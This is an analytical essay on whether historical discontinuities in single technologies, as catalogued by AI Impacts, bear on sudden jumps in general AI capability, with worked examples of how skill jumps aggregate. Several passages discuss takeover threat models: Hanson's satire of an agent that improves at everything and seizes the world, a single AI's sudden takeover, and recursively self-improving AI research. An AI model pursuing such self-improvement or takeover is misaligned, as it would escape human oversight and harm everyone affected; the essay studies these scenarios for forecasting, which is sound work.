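# Does the record of sudden jumps in single technologies apply to general AI capability?

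## What the record of technological jumps contains

Technologies mostly improve in small steps, and a plot of the best performance so far against time often gives a fairly regular curve. Occasionally a single invention or construction lands far above where the curve was heading. Researchers who study the future of AI call such a step a discontinuity, and they measure it by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. They have looked for discontinuities in the history of ships, bridges, explosives and many other technologies because the findings might bear on whether AI systems could go from modest to very strong abilities with little warning.

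The historical record is hard to apply to AI because nearly every curve in it is a narrow metric, a measure of one attribute such as height, speed or energy per kilogram, while many people expect AI to do many different things. A jump in the height of the tallest building is easy to define, but it is much less clear what would count as a jump in a system that writes, programs and reads X-rays, or whether the frequency of jumps in height has any bearing on jumps in something so broad. Whether the record applies to AI at all depends partly on what it contains.

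### How AI Impacts searched for jumps

Most of the evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo were the main contributors to its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded over several years and last updated in March 2021. They wanted a baseline for expectations about AI, which evidence about AI itself could then shift. Jumps mattered to them because advanced AI that arrives in a large jump is arguably more likely to surprise people and to move a lot of power at once. In that case, it would make more sense to study how to prepare than to extrapolate present trends.

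AI Impacts searched informally for possible jumps. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the team gathered around ninety suggestions from a Facebook question, a Quora question, private conversations and a cash bounty, and found some more by searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. The team left around fifty of the suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

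Most suggestions were technologies, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, so the team had to choose what to measure. For a cotton gin, that could be the amount of cotton one worker cleans in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or the number of workers injured. The team favoured metrics that looked likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. They left out metrics that jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

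For each new record in a trend, they took the improvement over the previous record, worked out how long the old rate of progress would have needed to produce it, and subtracted the time that had really passed:

*discontinuity in years = (size of the step ÷ past yearly rate) − years elapsed since the last record*

In the project's example, a metric stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development raises it to 800. The increase of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, it does not count catching up. If a century passes without progress and then a century's worth of expected progress comes at once, the discontinuity is zero.

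Where a trend grows exponentially, by a steady percentage, the same calculation uses logarithms, so what matters is how many times larger the new record is than the old one. The result therefore depends on which curve the researchers think the past followed. They assumed a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly had another shape, and generally did not look for a better fit. They also reassessed the trend as they moved through the history, keeping the old rate after one surprising record but generally recognising a new, faster rate after two in a row.

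AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten to a hundred years moderate and one of a hundred years or more large. It also labels a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* lists Rouen Cathedral as a 307-year discontinuity in 1876 because it stood 3.7 metres taller than the church of St Nikolai, which had set the record two years before. Over the very long run, the record for the tallest freestanding structure still standing had grown by only about a centimetre a year, so 3.7 metres equalled roughly three centuries of growth. The team did not count Rouen as robust.

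### What they found

The investigation covered 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of them had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and fifteen had at least one of more than a hundred years.

| | All over ten years | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Distinct events behind them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |

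The bottom row is probably the most informative, because one event can produce a jump in several closely related trends, and researchers can define as many related trends as they like. The first pyramid, for instance, counts separately in three of the four height trends.

The ten events in the last column are the Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BC), the steamship SS Great Eastern (1858), the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables (1858 and 1866), the Paris Gun (1918), the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919), the George Washington Bridge (1931), the first nuclear weapons (1945), the first intercontinental ballistic missile (1957) and the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 (1987). YBa2Cu3O7 is a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at far higher temperatures than earlier materials.

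Some of these jumps are very narrow. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,085 years ahead of trend in the speed of sending a 140-character message. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have crossed the Atlantic faster by ship, and a metric based on long letters would have shown no progress in 1858.

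Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change of rate, and in fourteen of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and after 1987 it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. If the pattern is real, a jump is a sign of more fast progress to come, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking before anyone relies on it.

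About a third of the trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. On average, such jumps made up 14% of all the progress in a trend. That was more than Grace had expected, though she still describes discontinuities as not that common. Many of the trends run for centuries or millennia, so the yearly rate is low, averaging about one large, robust jump per trend per thousand years.

AI Impacts offers these frequencies only as a loose upper bound for similar trends, not as estimates for technology in general, because the team picked trends that looked likely to jump. The frequencies could also be too low, since the researchers examined some trends only for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them. The data are also rough. Grace expected further work to correct many details, but said she would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

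Neither the 32% nor the one in a thousand years should be read as the chance of a jump in AI, because the sample is not random and whether AI belongs among "similar trends" is the question in dispute. AI Impacts did use the record as a starting point. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad human-level ability), the group was unconvinced by the arguments that a large discontinuity is more likely in AI than the base rate for all technologies, which it called extremely low. It added that many thinkers disagree and that it considers the question open.

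### Two jumps that someone decided to build

The oldest of the ten events, a jump in the height of structures, is also one of the largest. Tall structures were rare before the Egyptian pyramids. The World Economic Forum's timeline (2019) lists the Tower of Jericho and then, nearly four thousand years later, the Anu Ziggurat, a temple platform in the Sumerian city of Uruk. By Grace's account, the record height took seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. The step pyramid of King Djoser then raised it to 62.5 metres.

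On an exponential trend, growth should be compared in multiples. All the growth before the pyramid had multiplied the record height by 2.6, and the pyramid alone multiplied it by 4.8. AI Impacts estimates that the pyramid was roughly 9,000 years ahead of trend, but the exact number deserves little weight because it rests on a handful of very old records. Grace wonders in a footnote whether the ziggurat's 13 metres leaves out the temple on top, which appears to be about as tall as the ziggurat itself. She doubts that including it would change the conclusion, and the pyramid would still be a big departure from the trend, at more than twice the height of any earlier structure.

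The Step Pyramid's height seems to have come from a change of plan. Egyptian builders already made mastabas, which are flat-topped rectangular tombs. According to World History Encyclopedia's *The Step Pyramid of Djoser at Saqqara*, the architect Imhotep reproduced in stone what earlier builders had made of mud brick and reeds, and the monument went through several mastaba-like designs before it became six such levels stacked together. The builders set the stones at an inward slope to stop the mass from breaking apart. The pyramid thus involved new technique, but also a ruler who wanted a colossal tomb and could command the labour for it.

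Within about a hundred years, five successive pyramids raised the height record to 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, and nobody exceeded the tallest pyramid's height by more than a fifth until the Eiffel Tower in 1889.

The SS Great Eastern is a better documented case of the same kind. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it with John Scott Russell to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. It was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. There is no long data series for the largest ship of any type, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. These are a reasonable stand-in because the liner RMS Persia, the largest ship in the world three years before the Great Eastern, was only slightly bigger than they were.

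The Navy's record tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) grew from 1,522 in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, a factor of 2.5 in 218 years. The Great Eastern, at 22,990 tons, exceeded that record by a factor of 6. At the earlier exponential rate, that increase would have taken about 419 years. It took three, so the discontinuity is 416 years. Measured by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, the discontinuity is 407 years.

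Those figures depend heavily on the assumed curve. Warship sizes had been growing faster and faster, and a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity as it approaches a definite date, fits them well. On that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 years early by tonnage. But the hyperbola reaches infinity in about 1869, when a ship of any size would have been on schedule, so no ship launched in 1858 could have been more than 11 years early.

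Nuño Sempere examined the ship independently in *Discontinuous Progress*, using length instead, and got about 40 years. Unlike the earlier figure, this is the time until another ship overtook it, which the RMS Oceanic did in 1899. The jump also looks smaller in length than in volume, because a ship not quite twice as long can hold six times as much. The ship was extraordinary by either method, though it is hard to say exactly how extraordinary.

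It was also a commercial failure. Its first voyage to America earned $120,000, when the company had expected $700,000. It never sailed the Far East route it was meant for because there was too little traffic. Its owners never filled the holds, and after years of losses they sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable, including the second transatlantic cable on the list of ten. AI Impacts attributes its size to a mix of poor business sense and real innovation, such as its double iron hull and watertight compartments. Sempere concludes that one person who explores, or simply ignores the economics, can cause a fair-sized discontinuity. He also warns that he noticed the case because it was surprising, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen.

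The Paris Gun may belong with these two. This German weapon could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but it was inaccurate and had a small payload. Grace suggests that firing a shell that high might have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth doing. In cases like this, the timing of the jump reflects when somebody wanted a great deal of one attribute and accepted worse performance on others. A metric can jump this way without a sudden advance in what engineers know how to do.

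### The two AI trends

The investigation included two measures of AI performance, and neither had a jump of ten years.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another on standard hardware and gives each an Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018 and finds a nearly straight line, with no notable break in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The one irregularity is a jump in 2008 worth four years of progress. That jump is partly an artefact, because the association moved some programs to a faster computer at about the same time as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead.

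The other was image recognition. In the annual ImageNet contest, programs label photographs. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, the best entry in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, and every team in 2011 still got at least a quarter of the images wrong. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that learned from examples, got 16.4% wrong. Many people remember this as when modern AI took off.

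AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet only three years ahead of trend on the raw error rate. AI Impacts doubts that the raw rate is the right scale, because cutting the error from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. By its estimates, AlexNet was four years ahead on a logarithmic scale and six years ahead on the reciprocal of the error rate.

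The AlexNet result is weak evidence of smoothness. The contest had run only twice before, which is the minimum the method allows, and two points cannot show the shape of a trend. Progress between them was also quick, so even a big improvement would equal only a few years of progress at that rate. The chess result is much firmer because it rests on more than thirty years of data. Still, as Grace says, two trends are not very many. Like most of the others, they are also narrow metrics, and neither AlexNet nor the best chess program of 2012 could do the other's task.

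## Deciding what "general" means in the claim that AI is unprecedented

Nearly every technology in AI Impacts' record does one thing. People who doubt that the record applies to AI often say that AI is different because it is general, but they don't all mean the same thing by "general". In 2023 a group of researchers claimed to have found "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's language model GPT-4. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that they pointed to its success at novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), critics largely agreed that the model could do these things but disputed whether this amounted to general intelligence.

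Aguilera Briones also tested the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on the full range of human mental abilities or on how efficiently a system learns. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence of how much labour AI had replaced. One person chose and scored the definitions, so each verdict is tentative. Still, two people using different definitions could disagree about whether the same system is general.

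"General" has at least six meanings when applied to AI. It can mean that one system performs many tasks, that one method can train systems for many tasks, that a system learns new tasks efficiently, that industries of all kinds can use AI, that AI could replace human labour, or that AI could do research, including research on AI. These meanings have different implications for sudden jumps, and some of them also apply to older technologies.

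### One system that performs many tasks

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most familiar meaning a mathematical form in 2007. They defined universal intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To apply their formula, one would take every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, weight the agent's expected score in each, and add up the results:

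*universal intelligence = sum over all environments of (2^(−complexity) × expected score)*

The formula gives more weight to simpler environments, measuring an environment's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. No method can calculate that length for every environment, so the formula serves as a definition but can't be used as a test.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a testable definition, in which AGI is an AI that does at least as well as a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and the long-term storage of memories. They come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of mental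 testing. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

Progress of this kind can come in depth, meaning how well a system performs, or in breadth, meaning how many kinds of task it can do. Ten of the 30 points that separate the two models came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. Other programs had been labelling photographs and transcribing speech for years. A measure of breadth can therefore jump when a developer combines existing abilities in one system, even if the best performance at each task has not improved. Whether such a jump matters depends on how much more the combined system can do than the separate programs could.

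A high total is also poor evidence that a system is general. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging the ten scores can hide the complete absence of one ability behind exceptional strength in another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They say a system with a total of 90% but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. Showing that an AI is general in this sense would require a reasonable score in every ability.

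*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* goes further and argues that any reduction of general intelligence to one linear quantity is arbitrary, though it still treats general intelligence as achieving many goals in many environments. On this view, a system can fail at something obvious and still have outstanding general intelligence. There would also be no single curve on which to look for a jump.

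No steamship or telegraph had this kind of generality, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat humans as the only existing example. The claim that AI is unprecedented is fairly safe if it means only this, but it doesn't imply that AI is more likely to jump suddenly in capability.

### Whether there is one thing to improve

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, suspects that "intelligence" may just mean being better at many mental tasks. He made the point in a short 2011 satire, "The Betterness Explosion", which Hanania reads aloud and asks him about in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. In the satire, somebody discovers the basics of a theory of betterness and uses it to become better at everything, including the theory itself. After a few rounds, this person has better jokes, a better business and a better army, and can take over the world, so it seems very important that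 they be nice.

The story is silly because nobody can work on betterness directly. People become healthier, richer and funnier by different means. Hanson tells Hanania that some abstractions sum up what we want from the world without corresponding to any "knob" we could turn. If intelligence is just the ability to do many mental tasks, then Walmart is highly intelligent, because it employs many people who can do many things. Walmart also improves itself, but slowly. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of his exchanges with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson adds that useful innovations with a very wide scope are rare and usually need many small supporting ones.

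If he is right, generality makes a jump less likely. Many separate skills would have to jump at about the same time, and the record suggests that a large jump in even one measure is uncommon.

Scott Alexander answers a closely related complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). The complaint is that talk of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself more intelligent, depends on believing in a pure essence of intelligence. Alexander thinks it only requires intelligence to exist in the ordinary, fuzzy way that other concepts do, as a bundle of useful correlations. To say that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and gripping things. These abilities tend to go together, so one word can stand for all of them. If arm strength had nothing to do with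 grip strength or with winning fights, we could reasonably stop talking about strength.

Mental abilities are about as closely related. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.) He adds that GPT-4 does better than GPT-2 on both parts of the SAT.

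This is a good answer to the charge that "intelligence" is an empty word, but it does not show that general intelligence comes from a single mechanism that could be turned up. Hanson accepts that some people are better than others across many mental tasks, and asks what causes it. For AI, Alexander offers a candidate cause, arguing that a neural network tends to do better at a very wide variety of tasks when it is bigger, more cleverly arranged and trained on more data. Developers can change the size, arrangement and training data directly, but whether these amount to a single mechanism is a separate dispute.

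Alexander thinks we can say that Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but not necessarily whether he is more intelligent than Beethoven. This suggests that a very large jump in general capability would show up on almost any selection of tasks, while a small one might or might not, depending on which tasks the testers included. Alexander claims only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen.

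### One method, and efficient learning

A method can be general even if each system trained with it is narrow. DeepMind's AlphaZero, the usual test case, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. DeepMind used the same method for all three games but trained a separate copy for each, so the copy that played chess could not play Go.

AI Impacts had heard people claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in the ability to play a variety of games with the same system. If so, similar technologies might be unusually prone to jumps. In reply, AI Impacts mainly questioned whether anyone had cared enough about that measure to work on it. A measure that nobody is trying to improve can jump once somebody tries. For example, AI Impacts says the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns might rise suddenly if a rich person wanted some, without any change in the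 underlying technology.

The group also doubted that one jump, among recent progress on many fronts, would be much evidence of where to expect another. But it had not investigated AlphaZero, and it said that a substantial jump in recent AI, on a measure that people had already been working on, would make it expect more jumps around the arrival of AGI. Settling the matter would require a list of earlier programs that could play several games, and how well each one played each game. The objection would be weaker today, because researchers such as Hendrycks and colleagues now design tests to measure breadth.

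In a more ambitious version of the argument, a single fairly simple method is enough for intelligence. A simple and valuable invention might arrive in a few steps, perhaps only one, so each step would be huge. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and jumps are still rare. The argument is also weaker if researchers already have the method and mainly lack the hardware to run it at sufficient scale. The general method could then be a reason to expect smooth progress, since progress that depends on hardware is traditionally expected to be steady.

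Programmable computers are a partial precedent. One machine can run any number of programs, but traditionally a person had to write each one. Success at unrelated tasks, with little redesign between them, would show that an AI method is more general than a programmable computer.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks. Skill alone is not enough, in his view, because a developer can produce it with sufficient practice data. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, so its skill at chess shows little about how efficiently it learned.

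Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure this with unfamiliar puzzles. Aguilera Briones reports that the best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of a private set that humans find easy. AI systems have since scored far higher on ARC-AGI puzzles, but judging their efficiency also requires knowing how much practice and computing went into a score. GPT-5's zero for memory storage is also relevant, because Hendrycks and colleagues use that category to test whether a system can keep learning new information.

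Older machines did not learn, so the technological record has no real precedent for a jump in learning. A system that learns much faster could start with little skill, so the jump might show up in its rate of progress before it breaks any performance record. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson says he thinks a sudden takeover by one AI would require an extreme case, in which a system starts out knowing almost nothing and within weeks knows more than the rest of the world put together. He finds this very unlikely because he expects advanced AI's abilities to come mainly from a vast stock of specific knowledge and computing power, and much less from new general designs.

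### Generality in the economy and in research

When economists call a technology general, they usually mean that it has uses across the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) describes a view of AI as another such technology, alongside steam engines, electricity and computing. If this is all that "general" means, AI is not unprecedented. To show that AI is general in this sense, we would look for its use in many unrelated industries and for new inventions that depend on it.

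Electricity was general in the sense of being widely used, but it lacked most of the other kinds of generality. It powered lamps, motors and telephones, but each of these did its own job, and somebody had to design it. No electrical device of the time could do most of what a worker did or run a research programme. Wide use also implies very little about jumps in capability, because a technology can be used everywhere while its performance improves in small steps.

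Replacing human labour in general is much more demanding. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term Replacement AI for a system that performs almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than people, so that human labour becomes economically obsolete. They distinguish this from AGI, partly because it includes physical work. Small differences in wording can matter a lot. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. These forecasts are old, but the experts evidently expected a long delay between machines being able to do the work and actually taking it over.

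One argument for expecting jumps applies to this kind of generality. A machine has to be at least adequate at every part of a job before it can replace the person who does it, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. In AI Impacts' example, self-driving cars might be much better than humans at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to allow on the road, so bicycle safety could jump when the cars became common. AI Impacts replies that the same thing should happen whenever one process replaces another, and yet large jumps are rare. People can also often use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already do with computer navigation. They can't use every strength this way, since a driver who is still steering can't steer with a computer's speed.

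Past machines replaced people at particular tasks, but never at almost all of them. For changes this broad, Hanson prefers to look at whole economies. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he counts only three events in the last few million years that suddenly and lastingly raised the growth rate of the world's capabilities: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He takes this as weak evidence that such events are very rare. Yudkowsky objects that economists' growth models assume unmodified human brains, so the models may fail once the researchers are machines.

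The last kind of generality is the ability to do research. Hendrycks and colleagues call an AI recursive if it can carry out all of AI research and development on its own and produce markedly more advanced systems. AI Impacts notes that the resulting feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before, but it could look like one if growth accelerated quickly enough. The group was not persuaded that it would, since feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world.

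The nearest precedents are tools that help people make better tools. Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse, set out in 1962 to build computer tools that his researchers would use to build still better ones. The ideas were influential, but the team did not become radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky argues in Hanson and Yudkowsky that the gains were limited because the tools improved only a small part of the work. If something accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making it 50% better raises the total by 2.5%. An AI that also did the thinking would affect a much larger share. To show that a system can do research in the full sense, we would need to see it choose the questions, run the experiments and produce improvements without people doing the parts it can't.

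### Capability, adoption and effect

People arguing about precedents often mix up three trends: what the best system can do (capability), how widely people use the technology (adoption), and how it changes output or welfare (effect). A jump in one need not produce a jump in the others.

A technology can jump far ahead on one measure without succeeding on another. The SS Great Eastern was centuries ahead of trend in size but failed commercially. AI Impacts observes that nuclear weapons jumped in explosive power for their weight, but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

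AI Impacts gives a theoretical reason to expect smoother progress in the things people value than in technical measures. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets went faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would then get a much better gun at a much higher price, so bullet speed might jump while value for money hardly changed. AI Impacts does not know how well the evidence supports this reasoning in general.

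Adoption can be gradual for its own reasons. A company that writes a better audio player can copy it onto millions of machines almost for free, but most of those machines already have a player that is only slightly worse. AI Impacts acknowledges that human-level AI might spread quickly if it suddenly appeared, because it would be so much better than what computers already did. In that case, the rapid adoption would follow a jump in capability that had already happened.

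The record of jumps is mostly about capability, and the precedent of electricity is mostly about adoption and effect, so the two do not contradict each other. An AI could arrive well ahead of trend and still take years to change how most firms work. The slow spread of electricity is therefore weak evidence against a jump in what AI can do, and a jump on a test would not show that the economy is about to jump too. Makrehchi concludes that history offers no true singularities, only rapid changes that institutions eventually absorbed, and includes the printing press and nuclear weapons among the examples. Because that conclusion is about how societies adapted, it is compatible with nuclear weapons being one of the ten clearest large jumps in AI Impacts' record.

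Definitions of AGI can also mix up the curves for capability and adoption. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation or AI's spread through the economy. They also cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Profit depends on adoption, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions.

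The curves for capability and adoption are hardest to separate in research. An AI that was good at AI research could speed up progress in capability while only a few laboratories were using it, long before most of the economy had adopted AI.

| What "general" means | Curve it mainly concerns | Most relevant precedent |
|---|---|---|
| One system performs many tasks | Capability | No close match among machines; large firms, on Hanson's view |
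| One method can train systems for many tasks | Capability | AlphaZero; programmable computers in part |
| A system learns new tasks efficiently | Capability, especially its rate of growth | Humans; no older machine |
| A technology has uses across the economy | Adoption and effect | Steam, electricity and computing |
| A system can replace human labour in general | All three | Machines that replaced people at single tasks; farming and industry, on Hanson's view |
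| A system can do research, including on AI | Capability, then its rate of growth | Tools for making better tools, such as Engelbart's |

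## What combining many skills does to a jump

If general capability consists of many separate skills, whether a jump in one skill produces a jump in the whole depends on how the skills combine. Hendrycks and colleagues average their ten abilities, but in some kinds of work the weakest skill limits everything else, and in a record book only the best performance counts. The same jump can almost vanish under one of these rules and keep its full size under another.

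### Averaging many skills

Suppose an aggregate index (one number that combines scores on many tasks) is the plain average of n skills, and each skill improves by r points a year. The average then improves by r points a year too. If one skill jumps ahead by J years' worth of progress, it gains J × r points. Spread over n skills, this lifts the average by J × r ÷ n points. The average normally takes a year to gain r points, so it has jumped by J ÷ n years. If a share s of the skills jumps at the same time, the average jumps by that share of J:

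*one skill jumps by J years → the average jumps by J ÷ n years*

*a share s of the skills jumps by J years → the average jumps by s × J years*

If 100 skills are averaged, a 100-year jump in one of them moves the average by one year. AI Impacts would not count that, since it only records discontinuities of more than ten years. One skill would have to jump by more than a thousand years to move the average that much. But if 40 of the 100 skills jump by 30 years at once, the average jumps by 12 years, even though each skill's jump is much smaller than the 100-year jump in the first example.

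A jump is diluted less if the index gives that skill a lot of weight. The dilution also depends on how fast the skill normally improves, because a year of progress in a slow skill adds few points. If a skill that improves at a tenth of the usual rate jumps ahead by a century of its own progress, the average of 100 skills gains only about a tenth of a year.

In practice, all the skills will be moving a little each year, some by more than usual and some by less. Let σ be the standard deviation of a skill's yearly step, meaning the typical distance between that step and its long-run average. Let ρ be the correlation between the steps of any two skills. The variance of the average step, which is its standard deviation squared, is then:

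*variance of the average step = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²*

The first term comes from each skill's own ups and downs, and it shrinks as the number of skills grows. The second comes from pairs of skills moving together. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each contributing ρσ², and averaging divides the total by n². As we add skills, this term approaches ρσ² rather than zero.

With 100 skills and no correlation, the standard deviation of the average is 0.10σ, so the index varies a tenth as much as a typical skill. The standard deviation rises to 0.33σ at a correlation of 0.1 and to 0.71σ at 0.5. Even a million skills would hardly lower that last figure. Whether the skills jump together therefore matters much more than how many there are.

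AI Impacts found an average of about one large, robust jump per trend per thousand years. If 100 skills each jumped that often, at unrelated times and by 100 years' worth of progress, some skill would jump about once a decade, and each jump would add one extra year of progress to the average across skills. If a common cause made all the skills jump on the same day, the average would jump by 100 years once every thousand years.

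The correlation in the formula is between steps, not scores. Two skills that both improve every year will have closely correlated scores even if their jumps never coincide. The correlation between past steps may also not hold in the future, because a single new invention could improve every skill at once after decades in which they moved independently.

### When the weakest skill sets the limit

An average is a poor description of work in which one missing ability makes the others useless. The weakest necessary ability limits performance on such work, so the overall score is the lowest of the individual scores.

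Suppose ten skills each improve by 2 points a year. Nine stand at 100 and one stands at 20. If the weakest suddenly rises to 100, it gains 80 points, or 40 years of progress. The average rises from 92 to 100, which is only 4 years of progress, but the minimum rises from 20 to 100, which is the full 40 years. If one of the strong skills had gained the 80 points instead, the average would still have risen by 8 points, but the minimum would have stayed at 20.

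So an index based on averages can understate a jump in what a system can do from start to finish. But even if the weakest skill had risen to 500, the minimum would have stopped at 100, because the other nine skills would have become the bottleneck.

The same numbers can illustrate the argument about self-driving cars and bicycle safety, which AI Impacts calls "uneven skills". Suppose no skill jumps, and a job requires a score of 100 on all ten. The weakest skill takes 40 years to reach 100, and by then the other nine are at 180. If the machine then replaces a person who scores 100 on everything, nine of the skills used in the job rise by 80 points overnight. This is a jump in how the work gets done, since the abilities of the best system have only improved steadily.

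AI Impacts doubts that replacements of this kind often cause large jumps. It would take the argument more seriously if researchers had overlooked many such jumps, perhaps because they are hard to measure or look like something merely going from zero to one. This seems possible, because the team favoured metrics for which it could find data.

A related argument is that steady progress can bring a sudden payoff when it crosses a threshold. Steadily improving boats, for example, might at some point make it possible to reach the next island for the first time. AI Impacts responds with the example of a faster gun, in which the resources spent reaching the threshold use up much of the gain.

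This answer assumes that people can see the payoff coming. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years before the first bombs, even physicists generally didn't think they were possible, so nobody had considered the investment and turned it down. The United States tried to build them almost as soon as it realised it could. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that people seem to have discovered nuclear weapons only after they were already worth building. Early spending can smooth out a threshold mainly when people foresee it.

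AI Impacts also points out that even if payoff thresholds often caused jumps, we would still need a reason to think AGI is especially likely to meet one. The best candidate is competition with people. While humans do most of the work, going from slightly worse than a human to slightly better might greatly increase a machine's value. AI Impacts finds this argument weak because people vary in skill and the gap between person and machine varies by task, so machines would overtake different people at different tasks at different times. It would reconsider if people proved to differ very little in some ability that matters almost everywhere.

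That reply is the averaging argument again, which works as long as each task is valuable by itself. If the tasks depend on one another, as the parts of a research project often do, a machine may add little until it can do all of them.

### When only the best performance counts

A record behaves differently because it shows only the best result so far. AI capability curves are usually records, since they track the best system at each date. A rival method can improve for years without changing the record, then raise it by a lot once it takes the lead.

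In a hypothetical example from Grace, the height reached by rockets rises steadily, while the height reached by everything else starts higher but rises more slowly. When rockets overtake everything else, the overall altitude record suddenly starts rising faster, although neither trend jumped.

Suppose the older machines stand at 100 units and gain 1 a year, while rockets stand at 40 and gain 5. After 15 years both are at 115, and from then on the record rises five times as fast. This change of rate is not itself a discontinuity, but it can produce one if new records are infrequent. If nobody sets a record for five years after the crossing, the next record will be 25 units higher. That gain would have taken 25 years at the old rate, so it arrives 20 years early, which makes it a 20-year discontinuity.

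The real altitude record was much less tidy. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) finds that the heights reached by guns rose along a fairly straight line, well below the balloon record until about 1900. Then in 1918 the Paris Gun sent a shell up 42.3 kilometres, 227 years ahead of the overall trend. In 1942 a German V-2 rocket reached 85 kilometres, a jump of another 120 years. Guns and rockets both started below the record, but the record jumped when they passed it. The team may have missed some gun records, but it argues that even if the 1918 advance had been spread over the previous four years, each year would still have brought more than fifty years' worth of unexpected progress.

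Overtaking produces an especially large jump when a newcomer has to meet a minimum requirement before it counts. Aeroplanes, for example, had no transatlantic speed until they could cross the Atlantic. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the crossing required a range of some 1,600 miles, and early planes flew a few hundred feet. By 1919, when planes could fly far enough, they were about four times as fast as the liners. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the 1919 crossing 351 years ahead of trend.

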